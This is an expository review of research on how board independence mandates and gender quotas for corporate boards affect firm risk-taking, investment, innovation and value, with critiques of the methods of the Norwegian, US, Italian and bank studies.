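Comparing US firms with one another avoids much of the problem, because the Act applied to all of them. But the Act's accounting requirements may still have been a greater burden on firms with few independent directors, and many of those firms had to change their committees at the same time as their boards.

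*Revisiting board independence mandates* (Bowen and Taillard, 2025) avoids most of these difficulties. Suppose two companies each have nine directors, four of them independent, and each needs a fifth independent director. At the first company, one director is a retired executive who left the staff five years ago, so the company can declare that director independent and keep the same nine people. At the second, the retired executive left six months ago, so the company must find someone new. Both companies now meet the rule and face the rest of the Act, but only the second has changed its board.

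Bowen and Taillard report that return on assets at firms that had to replace directors fell by 2.7 percentage points relative to firms that could relabel them. The two groups had followed similar trends before the reforms. Overheads rose at the firms that replaced directors, and their workers became less productive. Bowen and Taillard think these boards lost useful knowledge of the business, especially the knowledge held by former employees.

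This result concerns profits, but an earlier version of the study, which Bowen described on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, also covered investment. The share of investment that went to research and acquisitions was 28.3 percent higher at firms that relabelled directors than at firms that replaced them. If the share was 40 percent at firms that replaced directors, it would be about 51 percent at firms that relabelled them. New directors therefore seem to have steered firms away from these two risky kinds of investment.

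Bowen attributes this to closer monitoring and to the new directors' limited knowledge of the firm. Closer monitoring may have stopped acquisitions that mainly served the chief executive. But a board that rejects a research project because it cannot understand the proposal makes the firm more cautious without necessarily making a better decision about risk.

Bird and colleagues, by contrast, found no significant change in average research spending or in how often firms made acquisitions. Their affected group may include firms that complied mainly by relabelling existing directors, which would dilute any effect of new ones.

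The relabelling comparison works only if chance largely determined which firms could keep their directors. Bowen and Taillard argue that it did, since a director's past employment was already fixed when the rule was introduced. But firms that could relabel a director did not have to. Grande Herrera, studying compliance with independence rules, found that firms that relabelled directors went on to have lower managerial quality, and that independent directors hired to meet a rule were more likely to lose their seats. If firms choose how to comply partly based on the quality of their managers, a comparison between the methods will also reflect differences in that quality.

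### Firms whose managers had avoided risk

Some firms took more risks after the reforms. Pryshchepa (2021), in *Disciplining entrenched managers through corporate governance reform*, studied firms with entrenched managers, whom shareholders or a takeover bidder cannot easily remove. Such managers can often avoid risks that shareholders would like them to take. After the reforms, these firms increased investments that were risky but raised the firm's value. They funded these by holding less spare cash and cutting dividends, and they could also borrow more cheaply.

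Pryshchepa traces the change to the independent pay committee. Firms that had lacked one began to give managers a larger part of their pay in shares and options, so managers had more to gain from a successful risk. Neither a majority of independent directors nor an independent audit committee had this effect. In these firms, the reform seems to have worked by changing what managers wanted to do, without directors having to overrule them.

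This fits half of the theory that a stronger board corrects both timid and reckless managers. The evidence for the other half, that risk fell where firms had been taking too much of it, is weak. In Bird and colleagues' data, the affected firms' profits had been no more variable than other firms' profits before the reforms. Share returns became steadier at both large and small affected firms, and at those with high and low Tobin's Q. That looks more like a general move toward caution than a correction of a few reckless firms.

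Litvak found that among foreign companies subject to the Act, those with higher idiosyncratic risk beforehand lost more value afterwards, relative to their matches. If the reforms had mainly stopped bad gambles, the riskiest firms should have gained value instead. Her evidence concerns the Act as a whole, so it does not show that independent directors stopped good projects, but it does make it harder to assume that lower risk was an improvement.

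The studies could all be right about the firms they cover. Entrenched firms could have invested more while the average firm became steadier, and an average across all firms would hide the difference. The studies also measured different things. Pryshchepa looked at what firms invested in, while most of the evidence for caution comes from the variability of share prices and profits.

### More patents in familiar fields

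Patents give a closer view of the risks firms take in research. A company can refine a technology it knows well, which usually produces something useful but seldom a breakthrough. Or it can explore an unfamiliar field, where most attempts fail and a few become very valuable. Later patents cite the inventions they build on, so researchers often use citations to judge a patent's importance.

*Independent boards and innovation* (Balsmeier, Fleming and Manso, 2017) uses the regulatory changes to study firms that moved to independent boards. These firms obtained more patents and more total citations, but they concentrated on technologies they already knew and in which many other firms were working. The extra citations came mainly from moderately cited patents. The numbers of highly cited and uncited patents did not change significantly.

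Balsmeier and colleagues associate both highly cited and uncited patents with riskier research, since exploration should produce more breakthroughs and more failures. Suppose a firm used to obtain 100 patents, of which 5 became highly cited and 20 received no citations, and now obtains 110 with the same number in each group. The combined share of these two groups falls from 25 to about 23 percent, even though the firm has added safe research without giving up any of its risky research.

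The finding therefore does not show that independent boards discourage breakthroughs. There may have been a real effect on breakthroughs that was too small to detect, because highly cited patents are rare. One plausible explanation for the shift is that outside directors can count patents more easily than they can judge an unproven idea, so managers who want to impress them have reason to produce more patents. The results are consistent with this explanation but do not test it.

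### Directors who owe their seats to the chief executive

A rule that increases the number of independent directors can also increase the number of co-opted directors, who joined the board after the current chief executive took office. Suppose a chief executive inherits a nine-member board with four independent directors and five insiders. A new rule then leads the company to replace three of the insiders with independent directors, which raises the independent share from 44 to 78 percent. But all three newcomers are co-opted, so the board still has only four independent directors who arrived before the chief executive.

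*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) measured the share of directors at US companies who were co-opted, meaning they joined the board after the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs for poor performance. They were also paid more, without a matching increase in how closely their pay tracked performance, and their firms invested more. The share of directors who were independent and had joined before the chief executive took office explained the quality of monitoring better than the usual measure of independence.

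Co-option rises with a chief executive's tenure, and successful chief executives tend to stay longer. Even with statistical adjustments, it is difficult to separate the effect of directors' loyalty from the effect of the bargaining power a chief executive gains through success. Higher investment also does not by itself show that a firm took too much risk.

Bird and colleagues tested whether co-option explained their results by controlling for the proportion of independent directors appointed after the chief executive took office. That proportion was not significantly linked to the variability of share returns, profits or Tobin's Q, and controlling for it hardly changed the estimated effect of the independence rule. Co-option may therefore affect pay and dismissals more than it affects the study's measures of risk.

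Other evidence suggests that the new boards monitored more closely. Guo and Masulis (2015) found that dismissals of chief executives became more closely tied to performance at firms that had to adopt an independent majority or an independent nominating committee. Kay and Vojtech found no increase in how often affected firms replaced their chief executives. The two results are compatible, since a board can dismiss as many chief executives as before but choose the poor performers more reliably. Kay and Vojtech also found no reduction in chief executives' pay.

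### What managers tell a strict board

Even directors with no loyalty to the chief executive depend on managers for much of their information. *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, by Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira (2007), models a chief executive who gets better advice by sharing information with the board, but also gives the directors a better basis for interfering. The chief executive therefore has more to lose by being open with a stricter board.

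Suppose a chief executive would gain $10 million in pay and prestige from launching a product. Showing the directors the full test results would bring the chief executive advice worth $2 million, but it might also lead them to stop the launch. If a friendly board would stop it one time in ten, disclosure costs the chief executive $1 million on average, which is less than the advice is worth, so the chief executive shares the results. If a strict board would stop it half the time, disclosure costs $5 million on average, so the chief executive withholds the results. The strict board will then let the launch go ahead if directors approve any launch when they have seen nothing alarming.

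Adams and Ferreira conclude that shareholders may sometimes do better with a friendly board. Their argument depends on how much control the chief executive has over information. If directors can question the engineers or order their own tests, the chief executive gains little by withholding information. Withholding is also less of a problem where the chief executive has little use for the board's advice and the law requires disclosure.

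In *When Are Outside Directors Effective?*, Ran Duchin, John Matsusaka and Oguzhan Ozbas (2010) used the new rules to study what happened when firms had to add outside directors. They judged how hard it was to learn about each firm by how many stock analysts followed it, how much the analysts' forecasts disagreed and how accurate the forecasts were. Performance improved after outsiders joined firms that were easy to learn about, and worsened after they joined firms that were hard to learn about. The average effect was small because the gains and losses largely cancelled out.

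Other evidence supports this. *Changes in Corporate Governance* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that a mandatory increase in board independence can hurt firms that spend heavily on research. Research is among the hardest activities for an outsider to assess. Pryshchepa found that independent pay committees encouraged worthwhile risks only at firms where outsiders had good access to information. Bowen and Taillard's results on the loss of former employees are also consistent with this, though they measured the value of knowledge inside the boardroom rather than how hard it is to acquire.

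Armstrong, Core and Guay (2013), in *Do Independent Directors Cause Improvements in Firm Transparency?*, found that when firms had to make their boards much more independent, the gap between what insiders and outsiders knew changed, and to some extent so did the information managers disclosed. They suggest that firms can adjust their transparency to suit the board they have. But their evidence is about transparency to investors, and the directors of a company that publishes clearer accounts may still be unable to judge whether a new technology is safe.

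## Do gender quotas change how firms take risks?

A gender quota changes who sits on a board without changing accounting rules or managers' penalties, so its effects are easier to attribute to the board than those of the American reforms of 2002 and 2003. The results still conflict. Share prices at Norwegian firms became less volatile after Norway adopted a quota, but the estimated drop in volatility is probably too large for the new directors alone to have caused. A study of 39 countries found that banks became riskier after quotas, and companies in California spent more on research after the state's quota.

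### How Norway's quota worked

On February 22, 2002, Norway's trade minister unexpectedly told a newspaper that he supported a quota for women on boards. His party opposed the idea and he withdrew his support the next day, but two weeks later the government proposed a quota. *Valuation effects of Norway's board gender-quota law revisited* (Eckbo, Nygaard and Thorburn, 2020) traces what followed. Parliament passed the law in late 2003, but it would lapse if firms appointed enough women voluntarily by 2005. Only 13 percent of firms had done so by July 2005, according to *The Changing of the Boards* (Ahern and Dittmar, 2010). In December 2005 the government made the quota binding and gave firms two years to comply, with forced liquidation as the ultimate penalty. In January 2008, 77 firms had still not complied, but all had by April. Women's share of seats on the affected boards rose from about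 5 percent in 2001 to about 40 percent in early 2008.

People usually call this a 40 percent quota, but the exact share depends on the size of the board. The table covers only directors elected by shareholders, because employees at larger Norwegian firms elect some of the directors.

| Directors | Women required | Minimum share |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 33% |
| 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 6 | 3 | 50% |
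| 7 | 3 | 43% |
| 8 | 3 | 38% |
| 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 10 or more | 40 percent, rounded up | at least 40% |

The average board had five such directors, so a typical firm with no women had to find two.

Researchers treat the law as a quasi-experiment because legislators wanted equality between the sexes and were not responding to poor performance or excessive risk. The law changed nothing else about how boards worked, and no firm could ignore it because the penalty was liquidation. One weakness is that firms had almost four years of warning before the quota became binding, and Kuzmina and Melentyeva (2022), in *Gender Diversity in Corporate Boards*, point out that different studies date its start anywhere from 2002 to 2006. The last firms also complied just before the worst of the 2008 financial crisis, so the effects of the quota and the crisis are hard to separate.

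Some firms may also have avoided the quota by changing their legal form. The quota applied to public limited companies, which can offer shares to the public, but not to private limited companies. Excluding financial firms, the number of unlisted public limited companies fell from 288 at the end of 2001 to 87 at the end of 2009, and 156 such companies became private limited companies without giving a reason. Ahern and Dittmar regard the decline as suggestive evidence that firms were avoiding the quota. Eckbo and colleagues disagree, because the firms furthest from compliance in any given year were not significantly more likely to convert. But a firm that already had enough women on its board might still convert to keep its freedom over later appointments, so this finding does not rule out avoidance.

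Studies of volatility need share prices, so they rely on listed firms, for which the evidence is clearer. No listed company left the exchange during these years except through a takeover, merger or bankruptcy. Exits should not have distorted the results much unless firms arranged takeovers to avoid the quota, which would have been expensive.

### A fall in volatility that is too large

*Women directors, firm performance, and firm risk* (Yang, Riepe and colleagues, 2019) provides the most direct evidence on risk. It compares listed Norwegian firms with similar firms in Sweden, Denmark and Finland from 2002 to 2008, excluding finance and petroleum. The risk sample has 87 firms and 2,124 quarterly observations. The table gives the difference-in-differences estimates, which treat 2004 as the first year of the quota. The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if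 the quota had no effect.

| Measure | Average | Estimated change | Standard error | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total volatility | 39.0% | −11.4 points | 4.0 | 0.005 |
| Idiosyncratic risk | 36.5% | −10.0 points | 4.2 | 0.018 |
| Market-wide risk | 11.0% | −2.7 points | 2.0 | 0.170 |
| Beta | 0.63 | −0.20 | 0.09 | 0.030 |

Total volatility and idiosyncratic risk both fell significantly, but the fall in market-wide risk could easily be due to chance. Beta also fell, but Yang and colleagues advise caution about this estimate because the betas of Norwegian and other Nordic firms had not clearly moved together before the quota. When the start of the quota is moved to 2005, after which women's share of seats climbed steeply, the estimated fall in total volatility is slightly larger, at 13.3 points.

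The fall of 11.4 points is 29 percent of average volatility, which is large relative to the accompanying change in boards. In the study's yearly sample of 109 firms, women's share of seats rose by only 7.8 percentage points more in Norway than in the comparison countries. Boards in that sample averaged between eight and nine directors, so the difference is about two-thirds of a seat. The difference is small partly because the later period begins in 2004, before most of the women had joined the boards.

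Dividing 11.4 by 7.8 gives a fall in volatility of about 1.5 points for each percentage point added to the women's share. At that rate, a rise of 27 points would reduce the average firm's volatility from 39 percent to zero, and the quota eventually raised the share by about 35 points. No company's share price is perfectly steady, so either the first few women had a far greater effect than later ones, or something else made Norwegian share prices less volatile. Sila and colleagues' estimates for American firms also make so large an effect unlikely, since they suggest that a 30-point rise would lower volatility by at most about 7 percent within the year.

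The study's method makes it hard to rule out a national cause. Yang and colleagues measured each firm's sensitivity to the EuroStoxx 50, an index of large companies in the euro area. Norway does not use the euro, and some news moves shares in Oslo without moving that index. The calculation counts those movements as idiosyncratic risk. If the Oslo market became calmer relative to its neighbors after 2003, idiosyncratic risk would appear to fall at every Norwegian firm, regardless of who sat on its board.

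The financial crisis may also have affected the figures. Yang and colleagues stopped at 2008 because the crisis hit the four countries differently, but they calculated volatility from returns over the following year, so their later observations include part of the crisis. The study is good evidence that volatility fell at Norwegian firms relative to their neighbors, but only weak evidence that women directors caused the fall.

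### The dispute over firm value

If the quota had forced firms to accept worse directors, their shares should have lost value. In a 2012 paper, Ahern and Dittmar reported that shares in 94 Norwegian companies fell by an average of 2.6 percent relative to American companies in the same industries over the five trading days around the minister's interview in February 2002. Firms with all-male boards did 3.5 percentage points worse than firms with at least one woman. Ahern and Dittmar also estimated that the quota later cut Tobin's Q by about 20 percent at firms that had started with all-male boards. In the 2010 version of the paper, they attributed the loss to the new directors' youth and lack of senior experience, not their sex.

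Eckbo and colleagues noticed that the five days included the minister's retraction. The interview appeared on a Friday and the retraction on Saturday, so investors could first respond to the retraction on Monday. They found no significant movement in share prices on Friday and a fall of 2.0 percent on Monday. Taken at face value, this result means that shares fell on news that made the quota less likely.

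They then showed that even Monday's fall could be chance. Ahern and Dittmar's calculation assumed that the 94 share prices moved independently, apart from industry-wide movements. But shares on one exchange tend to rise and fall together, so 94 falling prices provide much less evidence than 94 separate experiments would. If N firms have equally variable returns and the correlation between any two is ρ, the true standard error of their average exceeds the naive one by this factor:

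√(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

With 94 firms and a correlation of 0.10, which is typical for Oslo, the factor is √10.3, or about 3.2. After allowing for the correlation, Eckbo and colleagues found no significant change on any of the five days.

The volatility estimates have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues adjusted their standard errors for correlation between observations of the same firm, but not for shocks that hit all Norwegian firms in the same quarter. If the correct standard error for total volatility were 8 points instead of 4, the 11.4-point fall would no longer be statistically significant.

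The 20 percent loss in Tobin's Q also looks fragile. Ahern and Dittmar used a firm's share of women directors in 2002 to predict how much its board would have to change. But firms with more women in 2002 were also larger, and Eckbo and colleagues got similar results when they used firm size instead. The difference in Q appeared only in 2008, and it was no longer statistically significant when they removed five companies controlled by the Norwegian state. Those five had appointed women early and probably had better access to money during the crisis.

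Eckbo and colleagues also followed share returns from February 2002 to April 2008 and found no significant difference between firms that began with all-male boards and the rest. Their results leave little support for a loss of 20 percent, though they don't prove that the quota cost shareholders nothing. Like the results on firm value from the 41 countries, they provide little evidence about risk.

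### Fewer layoffs

*A Female Style in Corporate Leadership?* (Matsa and Miller, 2012) matched 104 listed Norwegian companies with similar unlisted companies in Norway and with listed and unlisted companies elsewhere in Scandinavia. Its main estimate is how much the gap in behavior between listed and unlisted firms changed in Norway after 2006, minus how much it changed in the other countries.

The quota made affected firms 25 percentage points less likely to cut their workforce by more than 1 percent in a given year. Across the whole sample, firms made such cuts in about 32 percent of years. Labor costs rose by 4.1 percent of assets, and annual operating profits fell by the same amount. Revenue, acquisitions and joint ventures did not change noticeably. Profits fell and employment rose most at firms that had no women on their boards in 2006.

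The effect on total employment is less certain. The main estimate is a rise of 36 percent relative to comparison firms, or about 110 jobs at the median listed company. When Matsa and Miller gave less weight to firms with extreme changes, the estimate fell to as little as 12 percent.

Eckbo and colleagues repeated the comparison of profits within Norway with more firms and a longer period. They also found a decline from 2003 to 2009, but when they extended the data to 2013, the average effect was no longer significant, and yearly estimates showed a loss only in 2008. They suspect that the crisis hit the two kinds of company differently. Miller has replied that firms which kept their workers in a recession should earn less at first and recover later, which would produce the same pattern. Matsa and Miller had also checked the previous global recession and found no unusual employment pattern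 at listed Norwegian firms, which supports their explanation, although one crisis is still not much evidence about how boards behave in such conditions.

If Matsa and Miller are right, the quota moved some risk from workers to shareholders. Suppose a firm has revenue of $100 million, wages of $60 million and other costs of $30 million, so its profit is $10 million. In a recession, its revenue and other costs fall by 10 percent. If it also cuts its wage bill by 10 percent, its profit falls to $9 million. If it keeps everyone, its profit falls to $3 million. Avoiding layoffs makes profits more variable, so on its own it should have made share prices more volatile. This is another reason to doubt that women directors caused the whole fall in volatility in Yang and colleagues' data.

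### Boards that needed one more woman because of rounding

Most studies of quotas compare firms that had few women directors with firms that had more. Kuzmina and Melentyeva found that, across seven European countries, Tobin's Q had already been rising faster at the firms with more women before governments announced any quota. If that trend continued, the comparison would make the quota look harmful even if it had no effect.

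Their alternative relies on rounding. Under a 25 percent rule, a board of eight needs two women, which is exactly 25 percent, but a board of nine needs three, which is 33 percent. Firms with eight and nine directors should be much alike, and they could not have known in advance which percentage the government would choose. Kuzmina and Melentyeva compared how the firms in such pairs changed between the three years before a quota's announcement and the three years after its deadline. They used each board's size before the announcement, so firms could not affect the comparison by later adding or removing a seat.

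Nearly 60 percent of the companies were British. The United Kingdom had only a voluntary 2011 recommendation that women make up 25 percent of the largest companies' boards by 2015. Rounding still had an effect. Women's share rose by 6.5 percentage points more on boards that had started with five directors than on boards that had started with four. Full compliance would have produced a gap of 15 points.

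Firms that needed the extra woman became more valuable. The main estimate is that a 5-percentage-point rise in women's share of board seats increased Tobin's Q by about 1. On a typical board of eight, that rise is less than half a seat, yet it would have raised the average firm's Q from 1.8 to 2.8. This is an implausibly large gain, equal to the book value of the average firm's assets.

Kuzmina and Melentyeva reply that the estimate applies only to small changes, and only to the minority of firms that appointed an extra woman because of rounding. Share returns give a more believable figure. Shareholders in British firms just above the rounding threshold earned about 1.6 percent a year more than shareholders in firms just below it, or roughly 15 percent over nine years.

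The firms with more women directors grew more slowly in assets, sales and employment, and were less likely to have merger costs or to buy fixed assets. Kuzmina and Melentyeva conclude that women directors restrained empire-building, in which managers expand a firm for their own prestige. Making fewer acquisitions is a form of caution, and here it seems to have benefited shareholders.

Greater risk does not seem to explain the higher returns, because the British firms' shares did not become more exposed to the factors that move many share prices together. That test covers only market-wide risk, so risk specific to each firm may have risen or fallen.

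The employment results are hard to reconcile with Norway's. An earlier version of Kuzmina and Melentyeva's study even reported that firms with more women were more likely to cut their workforce, the opposite of what Matsa and Miller found. Both results could be correct, because the mostly British sample covers a different period and a voluntary target. But together they make it hard to argue that women directors run companies in one characteristic way.

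### Banks became riskier

*Gender quotas and bank risk* (Liao, Loureiro and Taboada, 2022) studied banks from 39 countries. After quotas were introduced, banks that had not already met the requirement became riskier themselves and contributed more to systemic risk. The effect was stronger in countries with low gender equality and few women working in finance.

Liao and colleagues think some banks obeyed the law by appointing insiders, which weakened their boards' monitoring. Women who sat on several boards may also have carried poor practices from one bank to another, and the quality of information about the banks declined.

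The evidence that risk rose is stronger than the evidence for why it rose. An earlier version, *Women on Bank Boards* (2019), used data on 469 banks from 2008 to 2017 and also found that risk increased, but attributed the increase to younger and less experienced women joining important committees. A regulator would need different rules to address inexperience than to address loyalty to management.

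A quota's effects are also hard to separate from those of other events at the time. Italy's quota, for example, became binding in August 2012, during the euro-area debt crisis. Comparing banks that had to change their boards with banks that did not removes the crisis's effect from the estimate only if the crisis hit both groups equally.

Italy also provides a more encouraging result. *Board Gender Quotas and Female Borrowing* (Core, D'Andrea and colleagues, 2025) compared listed banks, which had to meet the quota, with unlisted banks, which did not. Women's share of board seats rose by 18 percentage points more at the listed banks. Those banks became 1.4 percentage points more likely to lend to a given firm owned mainly by women, relative to firms owned by men. The new credit did not go to riskier borrowers, and bad loans did not increase. The results held under the corrected methods for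 staggered adoption.

Core and colleagues suggest that the banks became better at judging these borrowers, partly because they promoted more women to middle management. A woman's chance of such a promotion in a given year rose by 0.9 percentage points from a base of 5.2 percent. This is evidence that a quota can change decisions far below board level. The finding is compatible with that of Liao and colleagues, because firms led by women accounted for only 16 percent of lending relationships in Italy, and a bank could lend to them prudently while taking more risk elsewhere.

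Without a quota, the correlation is the opposite. *Could "Lehman Sisters" reduce bank risk-taking?* examined 480 banks in 39 countries from 2007 to 2016 and found that those with more women on their boards took less risk. Safer banks may appoint more women, as safer industrial firms do, or women a bank chooses freely may have more influence than women it appoints to satisfy a law. In either case, the correlation is a poor guide to what a quota would do.

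### More research spending in California

In September 2018, California became the first American state to adopt a binding quota. Senate Bill 826 required listed companies headquartered in the state to have at least one woman director by the end of 2019, and up to three by the end of 2021, depending on board size. Women's share of board seats at Californian firms rose from 15 percent in 2017 to more than 30 percent in 2021.

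*Corporate Gender Quotas Under the Lens* summarizes a study by Cheng and three colleagues that compared these firms with firms in other states. Each additional woman director raised research spending by 13 percent and spending on buildings and equipment by 2.4 percent. Cash holdings fell by 2.2 percent and return on assets by 9.5 percent, while debt did not change significantly. Cheng describes this as a shift toward long-term investment, which would reduce profits at first.

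Cheng also links the fall in cash to women's supposed aversion to risk, but the opposite reading is more natural. Cash protects a firm in a bad year, and Bargeron and colleagues counted the rise in cash after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as a sign of caution. A firm that spends more on uncertain research and keeps less cash in reserve is taking more risk.

The pandemic may account for part of the result. California has an unusually large number of technology and biotechnology companies, and demand for their products changed sharply in 2020 and 2021. If these companies increased their research in response more than companies elsewhere did, the comparison between states would overstate the effect of women directors.

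Investors seem to have disliked California's law at first. Kuzmina and Melentyeva cite three studies that found share prices fell when the state introduced it. They also cite Gertsberg and colleagues, who attribute the fall to entrenched boards' choices about which sitting directors to keep, not to shareholders' dislike of the new female directors.

### Where quotas stand now

European countries have continued to extend their quotas. Norway's now applies to private limited companies, and by 2028 it will cover all those with at least 30 employees or sales above 50 million kroner (about $5 million), according to *Director informativeness following board gender balancing* (Eckbo and Ødegaard, 2025). Only small firms will then be able to avoid the quota by changing their legal form. A 2019 amendment raised Italy's requirement from one-third to 40 percent, and the Italian regulator can fine a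 company up to €1 million before the board is dissolved.

Under a European Union directive adopted in 2022, the less represented sex was to hold 40 percent of non-executive seats, or 33 percent of all board seats, at large listed companies by June 30, 2026. A company that misses the target must select directors using clear and neutral criteria, and generally choose the candidate of the less represented sex when two are equally qualified.

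In the United States, by contrast, courts have struck down board diversity rules. A Los Angeles court ruled in May 2022 that California's Senate Bill 826 violated the state constitution's guarantee of equal protection, and a federal appeals court struck down Nasdaq's milder disclosure rules in December 2024. American evidence on binding quotas therefore covers only a few years, including the pandemic.

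### Why the results point in different directions

The supply of candidates may explain part of the disagreement. Norwegian business groups warned of a shortage of qualified women, and Ahern and Dittmar found that the new directors were younger than the men and had less experience as chief executives. But Eckbo and Ødegaard show that investors soon came to regard them as well informed. When directors buy shares in their own company, the price usually rises because investors assume the directors have favorable information. Women's purchases had no significant effect on prices before the quota, but afterwards they raised prices about as much as men's did. This measures what investors think a director knows about the company's value, not how well she judges its risks. Still, it fits with Liao and colleagues' finding that quotas raised bank risk most where few women worked in finance.

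The effect also depends on who leaves. Kuzmina and Melentyeva found that firms mostly replaced men with women instead of adding seats. Suppose a company replaces one man with an equally capable woman. Its board becomes a better monitor if he was the chief executive's old friend, but a worse judge of proposals if he was the only director who understood the company's technology. In Norway, the share of directors at listed firms with experience as chief executives stayed fairly steady at around 17 percent, which suggests that boards mostly kept their experienced men. Bowen and Taillard's results on American independence rules show what can happen when a mandate removes people who know the business.

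Firms can comply with a gender quota in ways that protect the chief executive. A bank, for example, can appoint one of its own female managers instead of a skeptical outsider. A quota can also lead many companies to recruit the same few women, who then have less time for each board. That does not seem to have happened in Norway, where more than two-thirds of both male and female directors held only one seat at the country's larger companies.

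Industry may matter as much as any of these. Matsa and Miller excluded banks, as did Yang and colleagues, so the Norwegian results and the results on bank risk describe different kinds of business. If a quota weakened monitoring in both, it could lower risk in one and raise it in the other. Industrial managers who fear for their jobs might become more cautious without pressure to invest, while less restrained bankers might take more risk because their bonuses depend on lending. The studies do not test this explanation, and there is little sign that monitoring weakened in Norway.

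## Directors' preferences, backgrounds and expertise

A woman who replaces a man on a board may be more cautious than he was, disagree more with the other directors, or know more about the business. Any of these differences could change the board's decisions, and studies of quotas usually can't separate their effects. The distinction matters when a company that wants to avoid disasters chooses directors, because it could look for cautious people, people who disagree with one another, or experts.

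### The "Lehman Sisters" argument

After the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in 2008, Neelie Kroes, the European Union's competition commissioner, said the crisis would have gone differently if the bank had been "Lehman Sisters". Christine Lagarde, then head of the International Monetary Fund, made a similar remark in 2012.

Women have been found to take fewer financial risks than men on average. The argument is that women directors are therefore more cautious than male directors, so boards with more women will choose safer policies.

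Many experiments and surveys support the starting point, but most of their participants were students or members of the general public. Few people of either sex become directors, and those who do may be unusually comfortable with risk. Adams and Ragunathan (2015) point out in *Lehman Sisters* that Lehman's board had at least one woman from 1996 to 2007, and two in 2004 and 2005.

### Are women directors more cautious?

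For *Beyond the Glass Ceiling*, Adams and Funk (2011) sent a questionnaire in 2006 to all 1,796 directors and chief executives of Swedish listed companies who lived in Sweden, and 628 replied. One question asked them to imagine winning 1 million kronor (about $120,000 at the time) in a lottery and then being offered an investment by a reputable bank that was equally likely to double or halve in value within two years. They chose how much of the winnings to invest, in steps of 200,000 kronor. The investment gains 25 percent on average, so people who invest little give up expected gains to avoid risk.

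Among directors who did not represent employees, men invested about 318,000 kronor on average and women about 61,000 more. The difference was 0.306 on the six-point answer scale, with a standard error of 0.170. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from women investing about 5,000 kronor less than men to 128,000 more. This is weak evidence that women directors like risk more than men do, but much stronger evidence that they are not noticeably more cautious.

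The directors also rated how closely they resembled short descriptions of people with various values. In the Swedish population, women care more than men about tradition and less about excitement and novelty. Among directors, both differences were reversed, and women also cared less than men about security.

Adams and Funk suggest that a career leading to a board seat is a less conventional choice for women than for men, so the women who choose it are unusually open to risk. In their data, female employee representatives, who reach the board by a different route, invested somewhat less than their male counterparts. This fits the explanation, although the difference could easily be due to chance.

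Women may also adapt to the people they work with. The Conversation's *Senior female bankers don't conform to stereotypes* describes a study of bank staff in which senior women were as tolerant of risk as senior men, and mentions adaptation as one possible reason. If women adapt after they arrive, directors appointed under a quota will come to resemble their colleagues, but they might stay more cautious if the senior women were already more tolerant of risk when they chose the career. Adams and Funk expect quota appointees to fall somewhere between existing women directors and women in general.

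The lottery question concerned private money, and nearly two-thirds of those who received the questionnaire did not reply. Even if private preferences carried over fully to company decisions, one appointment would have little effect. Replacing an average man with an average woman from this survey would raise the average lottery investment on a board of nine by about 7,000 kronor, or 2 percent. Such a small difference towards more risk-taking cannot explain the large fall in volatility at Norwegian firms after the quota.

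### Women in finance and on bank boards

People who choose finance may be even more unusual. Adams and Ragunathan reanalyzed data on business students at the University of Chicago, where 57 percent of the men and 36 percent of the women went into risky finance careers such as trading. On average, women would pay $29.47 to avoid a gamble, $6.15 more than men. But women who chose finance would pay $10.85 less than other women, while men who chose finance would pay $1.48 less than other men. Among students who went into finance, the gap between the sexes almost disappeared.

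Adams and Ragunathan then studied roughly 300 large listed US banks from 2006 to 2009. Because a bank's risk might affect whether it appoints women, they used an instrumental variable based on how evenly the directors' past working relationships were divided between men and women. The share of women on the board had no significant effect on volatility, the risk of default or losses on the stock market's worst days. Banks with more women were, if anything, more likely to have positions in mortgage-backed securities, the kind of investment at the center of the crisis.

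The instrument resembles one that Sila and colleagues found unreliable, so women directors may still have had some effect on risk. Adams and Ragunathan also found that banks with more women had a smaller share of bad loans, which they treat as a sign of better performance. *When do women on board of directors reduce bank risk?* (Birindelli, Chiappini and Savioli, 2020) uses the same ratio to measure risk. By that measure, the American banks with more women were safer, perhaps because they chose borrowers better.

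### German bank executives who had to retire

In *Executive board composition and bank risk taking*, Berger, Kick and Schaeck (2014) studied what happened when German bank executives reached retirement age. A bank that dismisses an executive may already be trying to change how much risk it takes, but a retirement at a fixed age is weak evidence of such a plan. They used difference-in-differences to compare banks where a retirement changed the make-up of the executive team with similar banks where the team stayed the same.

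German banks have an executive board, which runs the bank, and a separate supervisory board, which monitors it. The study covers only the executives, so it is better evidence about the people who manage a bank than about those who oversee it.

In the 2012 version of the study, Berger and colleagues measured risk with risk-weighted assets, which count risky loans more heavily than safe ones and averaged 59.9 percent of a bank's assets. The table shows how much a typical change in the team moved that percentage.

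| Change in the executive team | Change in risk-weighted assets |
|---|---|
| Average age falls by about 5 years | +2.7 points |
| Women's share rises by 13 percentage points | +0.15 points |
| More executives hold doctorates | A fall too small to matter economically |

The result for women is very small and comes from only 28 observations with an increase in women's share. It may also reflect a drop in experience. These boards had about three members, and after a woman joined, the team's average executive experience fell from more than 15 years to less than 8.

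Younger executives increase risk by a meaningful amount. Berger and colleagues attribute this to the executives' preferences rather than to a change in the range of opinions, because the age gap between the oldest and youngest executive hardly changed. But younger executives also tend to have less experience, which makes it hard to separate the effect of their preferences from that of their knowledge.

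The banks also chose the successors themselves, and a bank that planned to expand might have preferred someone younger. Berger and colleagues found no unusual change in risk when they pretended that each retirement had happened two years earlier, so the banks had probably not begun to take more risk by then. But that test cannot detect plans that a bank carried out only when the new executive arrived. The comparison banks also had no new executive, so some of the effect could come from having a newcomer of any age.

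### Why varied opinions produce fewer extremes

A board can also change its decisions without becoming more or less fond of risk. Suppose n directors each form an opinion and the board acts on the average. If each opinion has variance s² and any two have correlation r, then:

variance of the average = s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n

With nine directors, the variance is 0.82s² if they think much alike (r = 0.8) and 0.47s² if their opinions differ more (r = 0.4). The average opinion is the same in both cases, but the more varied board will make fewer extreme decisions because one director's unusual optimism is more likely to be offset by another's doubts.

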